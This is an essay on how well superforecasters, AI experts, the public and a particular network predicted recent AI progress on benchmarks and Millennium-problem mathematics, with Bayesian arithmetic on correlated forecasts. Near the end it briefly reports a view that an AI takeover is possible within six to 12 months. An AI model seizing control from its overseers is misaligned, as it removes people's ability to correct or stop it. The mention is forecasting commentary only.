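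The LEAP panel did only slightly better. Murphy and colleagues reported in 2025 that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The median for 2027 was only 10%, and superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. Todd, a member of the network who had publicly argued for early AGI, was slightly more sceptical about this event, the one that surprised people most, and gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

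The experts disagreed with one another far more than the groups did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of an answer before 2030. Their question was stricter because AI had to work alone and a journal had to publish the proof. Some people therefore did expect an early breakthrough, but the group medians don't show this.

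Mathematicians knew more than any of these forecasters about how hard the problems were, and few have close ties to the network. *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) describes mathematicians' growing alarm after the September result. In October OpenAI announced solutions to hundreds more problems, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their responses. Tim Santens had thought one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two very different problems. These reactions came from people who chose to send them in and can't be scored as forecasts, but they suggest that expertise in mathematics did little to prevent the mistake.

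Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who had predicted such progress. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves some credit, although with enough people making bold predictions, somebody was likely to be right.

### A mistake made inside and outside the network

The groups mostly erred in the same direction. Superforecasters, experts, the public and Todd all underestimated AI's progress on the two benchmarks, and AI researchers underestimated its progress in mathematics. Even the AI Futures Project, which expected rapid progress, had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up its own development as much as METR's report implied. Correlated errors evidently also occur outside the network.

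Todd forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public. Any weighted average of those three groups would therefore have been below 23% and still too low, since the actual score reached 53% a year early.

The groups' shared errors don't show that the outsiders copied the insiders, or the reverse. If three groups' errors were independent and equally likely to be in either direction, all three would underestimate the pace of progress on a given question one time in eight. They did so on several questions, but those all depended on the same acceleration in AI, so they don't count as separate tests. The tournament's two groups also both overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture, and nobody attributes those errors to the influence of effective altruists.

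Even so, this should lower estimates of how much outsiders add. If errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each group and 0.4 between groups, the superforecasters and AI experts who answered the tournament's question about Nick Bostrom were together equivalent to only 2.1 independent forecasters, compared with 1.9 for the superforecasters alone. If the groups' errors were unrelated, the combined figure would be 3.6. We can't infer the correlation between groups for AGI from a few years of results on short-run questions, but those results make it hard to defend assuming that it is zero.

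The forecasts that were too fast came mostly from company leaders and from *AI 2027*, which was too fast overall. A reader who had discarded those forecasts as biased would have been left with ones that were almost all too slow.

### How much credit the faster forecasters deserve

Forecasters who expected faster progress did better in this period, which counts against dismissing the network as an echo chamber. If its members had talked one another into expecting rapid progress without good reason, their forecasts shouldn't have been more accurate than outsiders'. In 2022 the experts had much closer ties to the network than the superforecasters did, and they gave higher probabilities to all four AI results. Todd's forecasts were also usually closer to the outcomes than those of most of the LEAP panel.

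If the members of a group are all right for the same reason, they deserve less credit than their number suggests. Suppose 20 forecasters all say that AI progress will be fast, and it is. A reader wants to know whether they have insight, which would make each of them right 80% of the time, or are guessing, which would make each right 50% of the time. The reader starts with even odds and assumes that either all of them have insight or none do.

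Each independent success multiplies the odds of insight by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Twenty independent successes multiply them by 1.6²⁰, which is about 12,000. If 19 of the forecasters copied the first, the 20 successes count as one, and the odds rise only to 1.6 to 1.

| How the 20 reached their answer | Odds that they have insight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each worked alone | 12,000 to 1 | Over 99.9% |
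| Four leaders worked alone and the other 16 copied them | 6.6 to 1 | 87% |
| One worked alone and 19 copied | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |

The same arithmetic applies to failures. If 20 people who all copied one forecast turn out wrong, the odds that they have insight fall to 0.2/0.5, or 0.4 to 1, which is a 29% chance. The superforecasters weren't copying one person, but a shared habit of starting from past rates could have produced most of their underestimates. Their misses on AI are therefore much weaker evidence against them than dozens of independent misses would be.

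Agreement among one person's methods deserves the same caution. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo was struck that the Project's three ways of forecasting automated coding had "independently" given almost the same date, but he had guessed the inputs for all three. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. If the date proves right, the three forecasts should count as closer to one success than three, because they all relied on Kokotajlo's judgement.

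Forecasts scored over a single period of fast progress also can't show whether a forecaster has insight or is always optimistic. Suppose one forecaster says "fast" 80% of the time when progress will be fast and 20% of the time when it will be slow, while another always says "fast". After a fast period, the second forecaster has the better record, and only a slow period would reveal the difference. The climate questions hint at this, since specialists who expected rapid progress there did worse than the superforecasters. The AI Futures Project has at least moved its dates later as well as earlier, which a forecaster who was always optimistic wouldn't do.

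Progress on benchmarks is not the same as the arrival of AGI. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. The record so far therefore does not refute the economists who expect slow adoption to limit AI's impact. Mathematics may also suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof but nobody can check a business strategy in the same way. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 Fields medallists who accept that AI can solve major problems but object to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark.

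Expecting a breakthrough in mathematics did not go together with accepting the network's wider views either. In FRI's 2023 follow-up, the sceptics gave such a breakthrough a higher probability than the people worried about AI did, so the sceptics were closer to being right on this point.

Events in 2027 will test several forecasts that followed METR's report, including the Project's and Paul Christiano's. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months. METR will deserve much of the credit, for its measurement, if the Project's forecast comes true. If progress stalls, the misses should count largely as one mistake.

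The tournament's next questions come due in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he has, a reader who started with even odds between the two groups should favor the experts 9 to 1. If he hasn't, the reader should favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91), because both groups expected that result.
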